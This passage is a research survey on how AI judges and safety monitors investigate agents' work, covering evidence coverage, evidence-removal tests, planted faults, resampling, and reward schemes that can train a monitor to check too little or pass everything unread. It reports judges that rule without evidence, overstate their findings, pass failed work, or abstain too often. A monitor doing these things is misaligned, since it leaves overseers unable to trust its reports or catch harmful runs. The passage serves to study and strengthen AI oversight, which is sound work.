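Evidence coverage is the share of decisive items that the judge opened. Someone first lists the items that settle each test case, and the log of tool calls then shows which of them the judge reached:

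$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|D\cap O|}{|D|}$$

Here $D$ is the set of decisive items and $O$ is the set of items the judge opened. In the employee database case from the first section, the decisive item was the row count of the original tables, so the full run had a coverage of 1 and the run that stopped early had a coverage of 0.

The hard part is deciding what belongs in $D$. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) gives criteria. An item must support the specific behaviour in question, not just share a file or topic with it. It also must not blur the difference between planning an action and carrying it out, or between attempting something and succeeding. The list can also depend on the verdict, as in the first section's speaker notes example.

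The log must also record whether the monitor opened an item or saw only an excerpt. In *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), which evaluates how agents use their memory, a program rejects an AI judge's answer unless the judge has read the required text in full and still has it in its context. Excerpts from search results don't count. Setia and colleagues applied a looser rule, recording a verdict as undefined if the judge never observed the relevant evidence.

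High coverage doesn't mean the judge used what it opened. The fact-checking judges that Xu tested often ruled against evidence they had just written down. Low coverage is more informative, because a judge that never opened the decisive item can't have based its verdict on it.

### Where a fact-checker loses the right answer

Pavlíček and colleagues tracked the evidence through every stage of an automated fact-checker. The system searches a collection for passages (retrieval), decides whether to search again (search control) and selects up to eight passages for an AI judge. After the judge gives a verdict, a program applies validation rules that can change the verdict to "not enough information".

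Of the 293 test claims, 228 came with evidence that human annotators had identified. A claim can have several alternative sets of evidence, each of which is enough by itself. At each stage, the researchers recorded whether at least one complete set was present:

$$C_i=\mathbf{1}(\exists A\in\mathcal{A}_i:\ A\subseteq P_i)$$

$\mathcal{A}_i$ contains the alternative sets for claim $i$, and $P_i$ is the annotated evidence present at that stage. $C_i$ is 1 if any set is complete and 0 otherwise.

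The system first searched small collections that held only annotated evidence, then full ones with millions of passages. The table sorts the errors that the simplest version, which searches once, made on claims with annotated evidence.

| What happened to the evidence | Errors, small collections | Errors, full collections |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
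| Found, but not selected for the judge | 2 | 3 |
| The system failed to finish | 4 | 2 |
| Complete in front of the judge, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The last two columns are not fully comparable. For web claims, the full collections held whole pages, and the researchers could confirm only that the judge had received a passage from each cited page, not that it was the right one.

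In the small collections, the first search always found the evidence, so more searching could not have supplied anything missing. Versions that searched repeatedly made two to nine times as many model calls on these collections without a consistent gain. In the full collections, the 28 errors in the second row are the most likely cases of under-investigation, but longer searches recovered little of the lost accuracy. The search agent found complete evidence for 107 claims but passed it to the judge for only 89, using eight to eleven model calls per claim. The single search gave the judge complete evidence for 115 claims.

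In the small collections, the system answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those 33, often because it required an explicit statement where the annotators had accepted an inference. On the other 18, the judge gave a firm verdict, but the validation rules changed it to "not enough information".

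One of the 18 was the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found the passage that refuted this and reasoned correctly, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule then found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Another rule, meant for claims about what somebody said, wrongly treated "states" as a verb in "35% of revenue goes to states". That rule withheld ten verdicts, seven of them correct.

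A developer who saw only the final answers might have told the judge to search more, but that wouldn't have fixed either problem. When ten different judges read identical passages, 391 of the 476 such abstentions came from the judges themselves and 85 from the rules. The researchers didn't check whether those passages were complete, so some of the abstentions may have been right.

### Removing the evidence

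An evidence-removal test shows whether a judge's verdict depends on its evidence. The tester takes cases in which the evidence justifies a verdict and makes two versions of each. One lacks the items on which the verdict rests. The other, the control, lacks the same number of other items. The result is the difference in how often the judge still reaches a verdict:

$$E=P(\text{verdict}\mid\text{other items removed})-P(\text{verdict}\mid\text{grounds removed})$$

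A judge that reaches a conclusion only when it has grounds for one scores close to 1, and a judge that reaches one either way scores close to 0. Without the control, a judge that abstains whenever a file seems to contain little information would appear to be following the evidence.

Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, designed this test for AI models that investigate accidents, vehicle defects and server failures. The models request items from a case file, then close the case or leave it open. Accuracy was a poor guide because some investigating bodies determine a cause far more often than others, so a rule based only on a case's source, and none of its evidence, had a balanced accuracy of 83.0%. The removal test keeps the source the same in both versions of a case. It showed that one frontier model closed nearly as many cases without the grounds as with them.

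*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler version of the test on AI judges. When the right evidence was mixed with passages about other claims, a judge with 9 billion parameters was correct on 186 of 300 claims and one with 27 billion on 156. When only the unrelated passages remained, the smaller judge still gave a verdict on 43 claims and the larger one on 21. The judge with the better score was thus about twice as likely to give a verdict without relevant evidence. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, since a model can remember facts from its training.

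Removing evidence completely is difficult. Bi and colleagues found possible restatements of the removed facts in 42 of their 62 test cases, and a judge may also have good grounds for its judgment that the tester didn't list. Removing evidence is even harder when the judge can inspect a working computer, because a missing file or log may look like damage. The tester would have to build a consistent environment in which the evidence had never existed.

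A test that removes evidence and rewards the judge for abstaining can miss under-investigation. Suppose a sound verdict requires three files, but a judge always opens only the first and then decides. If the tester removes all three, the judge finds the first one missing, abstains, and scores well. Removing one file at a time would show that the second and third never affect its verdict.

### Forced continuation

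The time-matched contrast that Zhang and colleagues used shows whether an agent's stops follow its evidence, but not whether another check would have helped. Forced continuation tests this directly. When the judge is ready to stop, the harness records its verdict $d_i$, makes it carry out another check and records the new verdict $d_i'$. If the tester knows the truth $\omega_i$ in each of $n$ cases, the estimated value of the extra check is the average reduction in loss:

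$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[L(d_i,\omega_i)-L(d_i',\omega_i)\right]$$

A monitor is stopping too early, on average, if $\hat V$ exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose a monitor is about to pass 1,000 runs. One more check on each run would catch five harmful runs it would have missed, but would also flag 20 harmless ones. With the second section's costs of 100 for a miss and 5 for a false alarm, the gain is $500-100=400$, or 0.4 per run. A check costs 0.2, so the monitor should have continued.

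Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, used a longer version on small search agents that answer questions requiring several facts. A separate model compared the passages an agent had found with a list of the facts it needed. One agent stopped without support for every fact on 511 of 1,000 questions. The researchers made it continue until it had full support or had searched eight times, which raised its share of correct answers on those questions from 16.2% to 32.3%. The gain was 26.2 percentage points where the extra searching completed the support and 2.7 points where it didn't. Making the agent use all its allowed searches on every question took more searching and gave a slightly lower share, 31.1%.

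Running the same test on a judge would need two controls. First, an order to continue may suggest to the judge that its verdict was wrong, so the tester should have some judges reconsider without making a check. Second, verdicts vary by chance, so the tester should measure how often they change when the judge runs again. When Pavlíček and colleagues resent 293 requests unchanged to their fact-checking judge, 20 verdicts changed.

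One extra check may also be too few, because some checks are useful only in combination. The tester could force one, three and ten more checks and compare the gains. But the judge still chooses what to check, so a gain of zero may mean only that it chose badly. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), a program stopped an agent from finishing and made it keep working, and the agent gave its original answer again.

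### Re-examining passed cases

In re-examination, a more thorough reviewer checks a sample of the cases that the judge passed, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The reviewer can be a person or a judge with a larger budget. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) did this in *Catching One in Five* with an AI judge that a company used to test its food-ordering agent. The automated gate failed none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them.

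The misses came from the gate, not from a lack of checking. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate did not use the judge's assessment. It failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. A miss therefore counts as under-investigation only if the log shows that the judge skipped a worthwhile check.

Rare faults make re-examination much weaker. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts are harmful, and a monitor's first pass flags 2,000, including 80 of the harmful ones. The other 20 are among the 98,000 it passed. If a reviewer reads a random 300 of those, the expected number of misses in the sample is:

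$$300\times\frac{20}{98{,}000}\approx0.06$$

Suppose a monitor catches 80 harmful transcripts and misses 20 among the 98,000 it doesn't flag. A reviewer who reads a random sample of about 300 unflagged transcripts has about a 6% chance of finding even one of the 20. By the sample-size formula that auditors use, finding none shows only that the harmful share is probably below about 1%. One percent of 98,000 is 980 transcripts, so the monitor's recall could be anywhere from 7.5% (80 of 1,060) to 100%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20, the reviewer would have to read about 13,600 transcripts.

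Risk-weighted sampling improves the odds. Suppose a cheap score picks out 5,000 of the passed transcripts as riskier than the rest, and these contain 15 of the 20 misses. The reviewer reads 250 of them and 50 of the other 93,000. The chance of finding at least one miss rises from 6% to about 54%. To estimate the total, the reviewer counts each miss as the number of transcripts it represents:

$$\hat M=\sum_{j}\frac{1}{\pi_j}$$

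The sum covers the misses in the sample, and $\pi_j$ is the probability that transcript $j$ was selected. A miss from the risky group represents 20 transcripts. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used such weights to measure how often an AI model misread police crash reports. Its reviewers read 25 of 1,467 low-scoring reports, so each report they read represented 58.7.

The weights remove the bias from oversampling, but the estimate can still be very uncertain. In the monitor example, one miss among the 50 low-risk transcripts would count as 1,860 misses. Even if reviewers found none in that sample, the low-risk group could still contain over 5,000. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) had this problem with AI scanners that look for flaws in tests. Its reviewers aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, but they struggled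 to find the 100 real violations they wanted, and their estimates of recall remained imprecise.

If reviewers check only flagged cases, they don't have to search for rare misses, but they also can't measure them. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compared AI judges with a human reader on 65 transcripts. At least one judge had flagged each transcript, so the comparison could not include a case that every judge missed.

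### Planting faults at different depths

A developer can measure a monitor's recall directly by planting enough harmful transcripts. Suppose the developer plants 100 among the 100,000 transcripts and the monitor flags 80 of them. Its recall is then probably between 71% and 87%. If real harm is equally hard to find, the monitor probably missed between about 12 and 33 real cases in addition to the 80 it caught. The random sample of 300 only narrowed that number to between 0 and 980.

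To measure how far a judge will investigate, the developer can plant faults that take different numbers of checks to reach. A leaked password might be in the first file a judge would open, or in a backup that it can find only by reading a log and then a settings file. Each faulty case should have a sound twin. If $F_k$ is the share of faulty cases that the judge flags when the fault is $k$ checks deep, and $S_k$ is the share of their twins that it flags, the score is:

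$$R(k)=F_k-S_k$$

This is the informedness that Han and colleagues used, measured at each depth. *EngTrace* (2025) used a similar control for AI judges of engineering calculations, crediting a judge only if it flagged an altered step and not the original. Its four judges identified at most about a third of 60 conceptual errors.

The curve should start at $k=0$, where the judge is given the decisive evidence and doesn't have to look for it. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) planted 553 faults in research claims and gave two AI judges all the evidence. One detected 61.8% and the other 57.7%, while an ordinary program that checked the same evidence found every fault. Some misses occurred because a judge didn't finish, but even on the cases both completed, each missed about a third, and more checking would not have helped with those. If a judge scores 0.6 at $k=0$ and 0.55 at $k=3$, its main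 weakness is judgment. If its score then falls to 0.1 at $k=6$, it is probably stopping too soon or losing track of what it was checking, and you can use the log to tell which.

Existing tests come close to this design. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) planted defects at three levels. An AI auditor could find the easiest in a single record, but had to compare records to find the next and redo a calculation to find the hardest. These levels differ in the reasoning they require as well as the amount of checking. *CAVEAT* (2026) varied depth more directly, but it tested shopping agents rather than judges. It placed the best product deep in 88 pages of results. One agent failed 50 times, each time buying a product from the first page.

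A judge can look thorough when planted defects take little investigation to find. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), an AI reviewer found nearly all the defects planted in diagrams of arguments, including circular arguments that it could detect only by following several links. But each diagram had only three to ten points, so the reviewer could take in everything at once.

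### When seeds don't resemble real faults

A judge that recognises a planted case may check it more carefully than usual, which would make its recall look too high. Some tests reveal that there is a defect to find. For example, the prompts in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* told the auditor that exactly one record or step contained a defect. This gives the auditor a reason to keep looking until it finds one and then stop, and neither behaviour suits ordinary work.

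Seeds can also contain accidental clues, as badly edited images do in airport threat image projection. In *trajectory-judge*, some faults changed how much money the agent refunded but left the original amount in its reply, so a judge that read the steps could notice the mismatch. A real agent doing the same job stated the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 of its refund replies, so a real error of this kind might not have left that clue.

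Developers could test for such clues by asking a separate model to pick out the planted cases using only the material that doesn't reveal the fault. If it does better than chance, the judge may be able to recognise the planted cases too. Developers could also make harmless edits to sound cases, using the same software that planted the faults. A judge that flags those edits is probably reacting to signs of tampering.

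The list of planted faults may omit real ones. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* corrected its answer key because some cases contained a second real defect, and auditors had been losing marks for reporting it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviewers looked for 150 planted errors, and any genuine error already in the material counted as a false alarm. A thorough judge can therefore score worse than one that finds only the planted errors.

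Even realistic seeds cover only the kinds of fault that somebody thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed, which appeared when staff used a long-running model internally. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures. Real incidents make better seeds than invented ones, but they over-represent faults that are easy to notice. Misses found by re-examination are especially useful as seeds because the judge has already overlooked them.

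## Can judges be trained to check the right amount?

Instructions did little to make the agents in the sixth section stop at the right time, so some researchers have turned to training. In fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This score, called the reward, always determines how much the model is penalised for checking, even if the penalty is zero. If the penalty is wrong, training can produce a judge that checks too little.

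### Learning when to probe

VeriCUA, in which a judge sends requests to a Probe, is the most direct test of this question. Wang and colleagues trained the judge but not the Probe. They first fine-tuned the judge on about 1,270 investigations in which a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, reached the right verdict. The judge then reviewed new runs by computer-use agents, and a program scored its verdicts against the true outcomes.

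Reinforcement learning often compares several attempts from the same starting point, but this judge gets only one attempt at each run. It starts from the state the agent left. The Probe's clicks can change that state, and repeating the agent's actions may not restore it. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the judge would have reached the same verdict without probing, so they made the reward depend on whether it had used the Probe.

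The table shows how often each judge agreed with the true outcome. All of them could use the Probe for up to two rounds.

| Judge | Desktop | Mobile | Web | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4, given examples | 81.4% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 68.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 75.9% | 74.0% | 59.0% | 69.6% |
| 4B model, untrained | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| 4B model, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
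| 1B model, untrained | 52.3% | 58.8% | 40.5% | 50.5% |
| 1B model, trained | 77.1% | 75.5% | 62.3% | 71.6% |

Without training, judges ranging from a 4-billion-parameter (4B) model to GPT-5.4 each averaged between 68% and 70%. The trained 4B judge reached 74.1%, and its Probe used 48% to 60% fewer tokens than GPT-5.4's. Most of its advantage came from the mobile test, and it only matched GPT-5.4 on the desktop.

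The evidence that the skill transfers is weaker than the average suggests. The models were trained only on desktop tasks, and the desktop test used new runs of tasks they may have seen in training. Training raised the 4B model's agreement by 4.0 points on the mobile test and 1.3 points on the web test, but each test had only 100 runs, so chance could explain both gains. The 1B model improved far more, but it started so low that part of its gain may have come from learning to give a usable verdict.

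Much of the improvement came from imitation. On the desktop, fine-tuning raised the 4B model's agreement from 73.7% to 79.4%, and reinforcement learning added another 2.6 points. The trained judge also chose more relevant checks. In 33 cases where the transcript lacked the decisive evidence, 61.9% of the Probe's actions sought relevant evidence, compared with 47.6% when GPT-5.4 directed it. Aimless scrolling and waiting fell from 16.2% of actions to 5.5%.

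The researchers also varied how many rounds of probing the trained judge could use on the desktop runs. It agreed with the true outcome 74.1% of the time with no probing and 82.0% with up to two rounds, and most of the gain came from the first round. The trained judge did as well without the Probe as the untrained judge did with it. Some of the eight-point difference may come from verdicts the judge left unresolved when it couldn't probe, since these count as wrong.

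### How sure the judge must be

This is the reward for each outcome:

| Verdict | Probe not used | Probe used |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Let $p$ be the chance that the judge is right without probing and $q$ the chance that it is right after probing. If it always reaches a verdict, its expected rewards are:

$$\text{skip: } p-0.7(1-p)=1.7p-0.7$$

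$$\text{probe: } 0.7q-0.3(1-q)=q-0.3$$

Skipping the Probe pays when the first is larger, which means:

$$p>\frac{q+0.4}{1.7}$$

If probing would make the judge certain to be right, it should skip probing once it is more than 82% sure. If probing would make it right 90% of the time, the threshold falls to 76%. A judge that is 80% sure would then get more reward on average by deciding without probing, although probing would cut its error rate from 20% to 10%.

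The schedule also rewards some useless checks. If probing can't change the judge's chance of being right, then $q=p$, and the judge still gains by probing when it is less than 57% sure. A judge that is 55% sure would therefore make a useless check, because the penalty for a wrong verdict is smaller after any probing. The reward also depends on whether the judge probed at all, not on how often, so a second round carries no extra penalty.

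These thresholds would work badly for a monitor. If 2% of runs are harmful, a monitor that passes everything unread earns an average of $0.98-0.02\times0.7=0.966$ under this schedule. A monitor that used an infallible Probe on every run would earn 0.7. Training would favour passing everything unread, even though the first check in the second section's worked example was worth more than seven times its cost. This is a calculation, not an experimental result. Wang and colleagues' judge scored task success, where failures are common, and their reward treats both kinds of wrong verdict alike.

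### Agents trained on its verdicts

Wang and colleagues next trained an agent on the trained judge's verdicts. The share of 280 desktop tasks that the agent solved at least once in four tries rose from 43.9% to 47.1%. An agent trained on the untrained judge's verdicts solved 45.7%. Of the 74 tasks that involved several applications, none of which the agent had trained on, it solved 13 before this training and 17 after. The agent trained with the untrained judge solved 15. Overall, the two agents differed by four tasks out of 280, which could be chance.

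The trained judge tried to use the Probe on only 4.3% of runs, compared with 5.7% for the untrained judge. The trained judge still agreed with the true outcome more often (81.4% of the time, compared with 77.8%) and had a lower rate of missed successes (4.6%, compared with 10.0%).

The judge was wrong or undecided on 18.6% of runs. Successful runs that it marked as failures account for at most 4.6 percentage points of this, and unresolved verdicts for 0.4, so it must have passed failed work in at least 13.6% of all runs.

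The reward schedule may explain why the judge probed so little. If a judge is right 81% of the time without probing, probing increases its expected reward only if it raises accuracy to about 98%. However, nobody has shown that more probing would have caught the failures the judge passed. Forcing the judge to probe a random sample of the runs it was ready to pass would test this.

### Learning to leave a case open

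A judge also has to learn that the evidence sometimes doesn't settle the question. Bi and colleagues took the case files for their evidence-removal test from Nautil, their collection of 731 real investigations into incidents ranging from transport accidents to server failures. Many of these investigations properly end with "cause undetermined". A model starts with a short opening record and a list of the other items' titles, and has up to 15 turns to reach its decision. If it leaves a case open, it must name what is missing.

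In one case, a small aeroplane failed to climb on two takeoffs and hit trees on the third. A later test found a weak cylinder, but it took place without oversight, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. An untrained model with 9 billion parameters blamed the engine and closed the case. Gemini 3.8 Flash also closed the case, although it wrote that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined.

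The main test had 64 cases and left out the server failures because another AI model had labeled them. The untrained 9B model overstated its evidence in 97% of its answers, presenting as established what the evidence only suggested. Gemini identified the right cause in 84% of cases but overstated its evidence in 91%, and it gave a definite cause for 17 of the 41 cases that officials had left undetermined. GPT-6 Sol judged the answers for these overstatement rates. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers and found lower rates, 81% for the untrained model and 55% for Gemini, so the exact rates are uncertain.

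The researchers fine-tuned the 9B model on 545 investigations written by GPT-6 Sol, which could see the official findings. Overstatement fell to 35%. The share of answers that named the right cause without overstating rose from 3% to 43%, while Gemini's share was 9%. The model named the right cause in 56% of cases, barely up from 54% before training, so it had mainly learned not to overstate.

The model became too reluctant to close cases and closed only 45% of those it should have. But the training needed the examples of unresolved cases, because without them the model closed or failed to finish every undetermined case.

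Fine-tuning also made the verdicts depend more on evidence. In the removal test, the fine-tuned model closed 26 percentage points fewer cases when the evidence behind its verdict was removed than when other items were removed. The difference was 6 points for the untrained model and 7 for Gemini. These figures are rough because they come from only 23 cases.

### When the reward is only the decision

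Bi and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 if the model's decision on whether to close matched the official finding and −1 if it didn't, with small deductions for faults such as citing items it hadn't read. Balanced accuracy rose from 69.2% to 83.3%.

That is hardly better than the 83.0% scored by the previous section's rule, which predicts from a case's source alone. Within a single source, the rule scores 50%, while the model improved from 60.4% to 74.1%, so the model had learned more than which bodies tend to find causes. The researchers had used 22 of the 64 test cases to choose which version of the model to keep, so its scores may be slightly too high.

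The same training weakened the model's dependence on evidence. The gap in the removal test shrank from 26 points to 16. When the facts supporting closure were removed, the model still closed 61% of cases, up from 26% before reinforcement learning. On the 20 cases where the removed facts did not seem to appear elsewhere in the file, the gap fell from 23 points to 5. The share of answers that considered other explanations dropped from 38% to 17%, and the average investigation shortened from 5.5 turns to 4.6.

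A likely reason is that the reward was the same for a well-founded decision and a lucky one. If officials had determined the cause, closing the case earned full marks whether or not the model had read the evidence for it. The model also lost 0.1 for each turn beyond six, which may have contributed to the shorter investigations.

Results on the 20 largest files fit this explanation. When the model chose its own evidence, it closed 93% of the cases it should have closed. When it received the whole file, it closed 61% of them but identified the main cause more often. Reading less made the model more willing to close cases but worse at identifying their main cause. A developer who checked only whether it closed the right cases would have missed the second effect.

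The first attempt to reward the quality of the reasoning failed badly. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, scored how well each answer supported its conclusion or explained what was missing, and the researchers added this score to the reward. By the tenth training step, the model being trained closed only 17% of the cases it should have closed, and it was heading towards never closing any.

Bi and colleagues suspect that the cause is how training compares several attempts at the same case. If every attempt wrongly leaves the case open, a reward for the decision alone scores them equally, so training favors none of them. With the quality score added, the best-written wrong answer scores highest and training reinforces it. A monitor trained this way might explain its doubts very well but pass every case to a human. Adding the quality score only to correct decisions avoided the collapse, but balanced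 accuracy then rose by just 3.8 points.

### Showing a model when to stop

Both of these systems learned when to stop mainly from whole investigations. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) instead gave a model pairs of investigations that differed in one decisive exchange. They used simulated doctor-patient conversations and had a separate model attempt a diagnosis after every answer. When one exchange raised that model's success rate by at least 50%, they labelled the conversation "stop". They then replaced that exchange with another question, chosen so that the success rate fell below 30%, and labelled the new version "continue".

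The two conversations are equally long and almost identical, so a model can't tell them apart by counting questions. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on ordinary examples instead, it became more likely to stop as a conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. Search agents showed the same clock-like behaviour in the time-matched contrast. A model trained on pairs was most likely to stop just after the decisive answer.

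On conversations about skin diseases, which were not in the training data, the paired method still did better than stopping after a fixed number of questions, but by a smaller margin. The untrained model and the one fine-tuned on ordinary examples both did worse than stopping after a fixed number.

The full method also trains the model on written reasons for each decision, but the benefit of including them is less clear. Before training, the model gave the right decision on 56.7% of a test set of paired conversations. This rose to 84.9% after training on pairs alone, but only to 66.3% when reasons were added. Liu and colleagues think the version without reasons had fitted the training data too closely. The full method achieved the best diagnosis results overall.

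That experiment did not involve judging an agent's work, but a developer could build similar pairs from a judge's logs. In the employee database case from the first section, one log would include a row count of the original salary table, and the other would include a row count of the table the agent had made. The judge could stop checking at that point in the first log but should continue in the second.

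Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, tried correcting a model's stops while it trained. A controller scores each search result $e$ for usefulness:

$$U(e)=\rho\cdot\text{novelty}+(1-\rho)\cdot\text{effectiveness}$$

Novelty measures how much the result adds to what the model has already found, effectiveness measures how much it helps with the task, and $\rho$ sets the balance between them. If several results in a row score low, the controller tells the model to stop searching. If the results are still useful and the model tries to answer before it has enough support for the right answer, the controller tells it to search once more. These messages become rarer during training and eventually end, so the model has to decide on its own whether to keep searching.

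A model with 3 billion parameters trained with the controller answered an average of 41.1% of questions exactly right across seven tests, compared with 32.5% for Search-R1, the agent from the sixth section that often stopped at the wrong time. Compared with a version trained without the controller, it made fewer searches on general questions (1.6 instead of 2.0) and more on questions that need several facts (2.4 instead of 1.8). This comparison is less certain because each of the other version's seven test scores equals a Search-R1 score to three decimal places, so they may not come from a separate training run.

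Xiong and colleagues also tested the trained model with one search more or one fewer than it chose to make. On the general questions, its score fell from 53.3% to 51.8% with an extra search and to 40.1% without its last one. On the questions that need several facts, its score fell from 40.2% to 38.1% with an extra search and to 29.4% without its last one. The model therefore stopped at about the right point on average, though some questions may have needed another search.

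The standard version of this method needs the right answer during training, as VeriCUA and Nautil do. A version that relied instead on changes in the model's own beliefs also beat Search-R1. For a judge, seeded cases could supply the right answers.

### Charging for checks

Much recent work on tool use instead tries to stop models from making calls they don't need. A common method is to reduce the reward with each call. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), R1-Searcher++ compares several answers to the same question and favours the correct one that needed the fewest searches. It would therefore favour a lucky guess made without searching over a careful, correct answer that took three searches.

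In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a judge with a penalty of this kind. The judge compares answers from language models and can run Python code. In one case, the task was to write a letter entirely in capitals, with at least 40 Os. An untrained model counted by reading, found 23 and 20 Os in the two candidates, and chose the wrong one. The trained judge ran code, which counted 58 and 60 and showed that the second candidate wasn't all in capitals.

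Training made the code tool useful. On the main set of comparisons, the untrained 8B model scored 65.5% without code and 65.7% with it, while the best trained version of the same size reached 75.7%. But on prompts about safety or general helpfulness, the reward for a correct verdict was 1 if the judge had run no code and only 0.1 if it had. Even if running code guaranteed a correct verdict, it would increase the expected reward only when the judge had less than a 10% chance of being right without it. Guessing between two answers is right half the time, so the judge could expect more reward on these prompts by not running code.

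That rule may do little harm where the only tool is Python, since running code seldom shows whether a reply is safe. A version trained without code did slightly better on chat and safety. The same rule would do serious harm in a monitor that needs to check files and membership lists to judge safety. The main experiments don't separate the rule's effect from that of the rest of the training, so they don't show whether the rule caused any missed checks.

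Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that a uniform charge can suppress useful calls, and vary it with difficulty. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, at least two of them without tools. If $d$ is the share of attempts that fail, a correct attempt keeps this fraction of its reward:

$$d+(1-d)\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is 1 for an attempt with no unnecessary calls, and shrinks with every call beyond the fewest that any correct attempt made. An attempt whose extra calls bring $\varepsilon$ down to 0.5 keeps 56% of its reward if 14 of the 16 attempts succeed, and 94% if only two do.

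Across three models, this method cut tool calls by 18% to 25% compared with standard training, and accuracy improved. With a 7B model, nearly all the reduction came from knowledge questions, where the average fell from 2.87 calls to 2.08, while the number of calls on mathematics barely changed. Chen and colleagues also changed how the model learned from each word it wrote, so the penalty may not explain all of these results. Their main comparison doesn't include a uniform penalty, so it doesn't test their argument against using one.

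Fewer tool calls can be a good sign. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents that thought longer and made fewer calls did better than those that called tools quickly and often, partly because a larger share of their calls worked.

Models can also stop using tools when training doesn't penalize tool calls. In *ParaVT* (2026), which had no such penalty, a model that analyses video went from 2.5 calls per attempt to none within seven training steps. Penalizing it for skipping the tools kept it making calls. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports a similar collapse in models that reason about images, but their accuracy improved as they abandoned the tools, and raising tool use to 100% added little. A fall in checking during training is therefore a reason to look for missed faults, but isn't proof of them.

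Rewarding models for tool calls can lead them to make unnecessary ones. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used a tool. With the bonus, one model called the tool more often on questions it would have got wrong without it, but also on questions it would have got right, where a call could only do harm. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward for any call led to many redundant ones. Teaching tool use in a separate first stage worked better. Models trained this way still made three to five calls per question after the tool rewards ended, while models rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one.

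None of these experiments trained the same judge with and without a penalty for checking and then compared the faults it missed. Developers of monitors still have reason to worry about such a penalty. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and each check lowers it by $c$. If 2% of runs are harmful, a monitor that passes everything unread averages 0.98, while one that checks every run once with an infallible tool averages $1-c$. Passing everything unread therefore scores higher whenever $c$ is above 0.02. Adjusting the penalty for difficulty, as Chen and colleagues do, wouldn't solve this, because a monitor that passes everything is right on nearly every run, so nearly every run looks easy.

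A developer could weight misses more heavily or train on more harmful runs, though a monitor trained on too many harmful runs may raise false alarms in use. Another option is to penalize only unnecessary checks. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) has a second model decide whether each tool call was necessary and deducts reward only for those that weren't. The second model sees the question and the request but not the result, so it need not penalize a sensible check that finds nothing, as supervisors did when they marked auditors down for fruitless investigations. *HiPRAG* (2025) scores each search step and reduced both unnecessary searches and failures to search when needed.

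The design in *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) would work well for cases with planted faults. It sets an allowance based on the number of calls in a known solution, penalizes only calls beyond that allowance, and separately lowers the reward when necessary calls are missing. A monitor's developer knows which steps lead to each planted fault and could use them to set the allowance. The matching case without a fault would need the same allowance, because the monitor has to check just as much to find that nothing is wrong.

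## How can a monitoring system make sure that enough is checked?

A developer can also change the system around a judge without retraining the judge. The harness already sets the judge's tools and step limit, so it can reject any verdict given before the judge has made certain checks. The developer can choose what the judge sees first and which cases get a long investigation, and can have ordinary programs do some of the checks.

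### Rules the harness can enforce

Setia and colleagues required a judge to list its suspicions before it saw any evidence. This step takes one call, and a harness could compare the list with the log before accepting a verdict. Their experiment did not vary this requirement, so it can't show how much the requirement helps. A list written this early also contains only the suspicions that the judge already had.

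A harness can also test the evidence. In *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), a model collects evidence about software, but fixed rules decide whether that evidence supports a verdict. A fault the model reports counts as witnessed only if the harness can reproduce it with a test specified in advance. This protects against invented evidence, but it suits software bugs better than leaks, because reproducing a leak could mean sending the data again.

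Finally, the harness can end a search that isn't producing useful results. Zhang and colleagues' harness removed the search tools after five useless results in a row.

### A judge with quotas

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets much stricter rules. Its judge looks for faults in research that AI agents carried out alone, from the first idea to the finished report. The 800 runs averaged 92 steps, and a log can exceed four million characters. A model given such a log and a general request for criticism tends to discuss whatever stands out near the end, so the judge must write a separate section on each stage of the work, from planning to the agent's review of its own report.

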